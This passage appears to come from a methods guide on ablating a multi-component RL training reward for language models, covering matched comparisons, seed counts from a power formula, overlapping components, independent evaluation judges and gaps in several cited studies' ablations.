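An ablation removes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. For the lease reward, the developer should compare six versions: the end reward alone, the full reward, and the full reward without each of the four components in turn. Every version should start from the same model and use the same prompts, group size and number of training steps. If a component needs a judge that uses a lot of compute, the developer should report how much it uses and perhaps give the baseline extra training steps that use the same amount.

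Zhang's experiment is a good example to follow. Zhang kept the tasks, settings and compute the same, changed only the tests that determined the reward, and ran each version with five random seeds. Zhang also decided in advance that a loss of 1.5 points would count as important. The loss was likely below 0.75 points.

The number of seeds depends on how much repeated runs vary. Verma uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

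seeds per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 seeds, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 98. If the standard deviation is 1 point, four seeds are enough to detect a 2-point difference. The developer should therefore repeat the baseline a few times to estimate the standard deviation before planning the other runs. Even five seeds for each of the six lease versions would take 30 runs.

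Removing one component at a time can miss overlap. If two components reward the same behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would do harm. Adding components to the final-answer reward one at a time can also mislead. In *TIER*, for example, the point awarded for calls that run helped only when the schema points were also included. When two components correlate strongly or depend on each other, the developer should also test them as a pair.

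Every run should report all the component scores, including any left out of its training reward. *RL-Struct*'s ablation was informative because it did this. The final evaluation should use the same questions and scoring program for every version, with a judge that didn't supply the training reward. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a baseline with random rewards and more than one family of models. In one experiment they cite, random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but gave other families little or no benefit.

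Many published results lack these comparisons. Verma's run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search-cost penalty paused at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty hadn't started. Fei and colleagues' memory writer improved from 47.7% to 55.5% on average, but they list seven ablations they haven't run, including one without traps and one without the growth penalty. They also trained the writer to imitate a larger model before reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.
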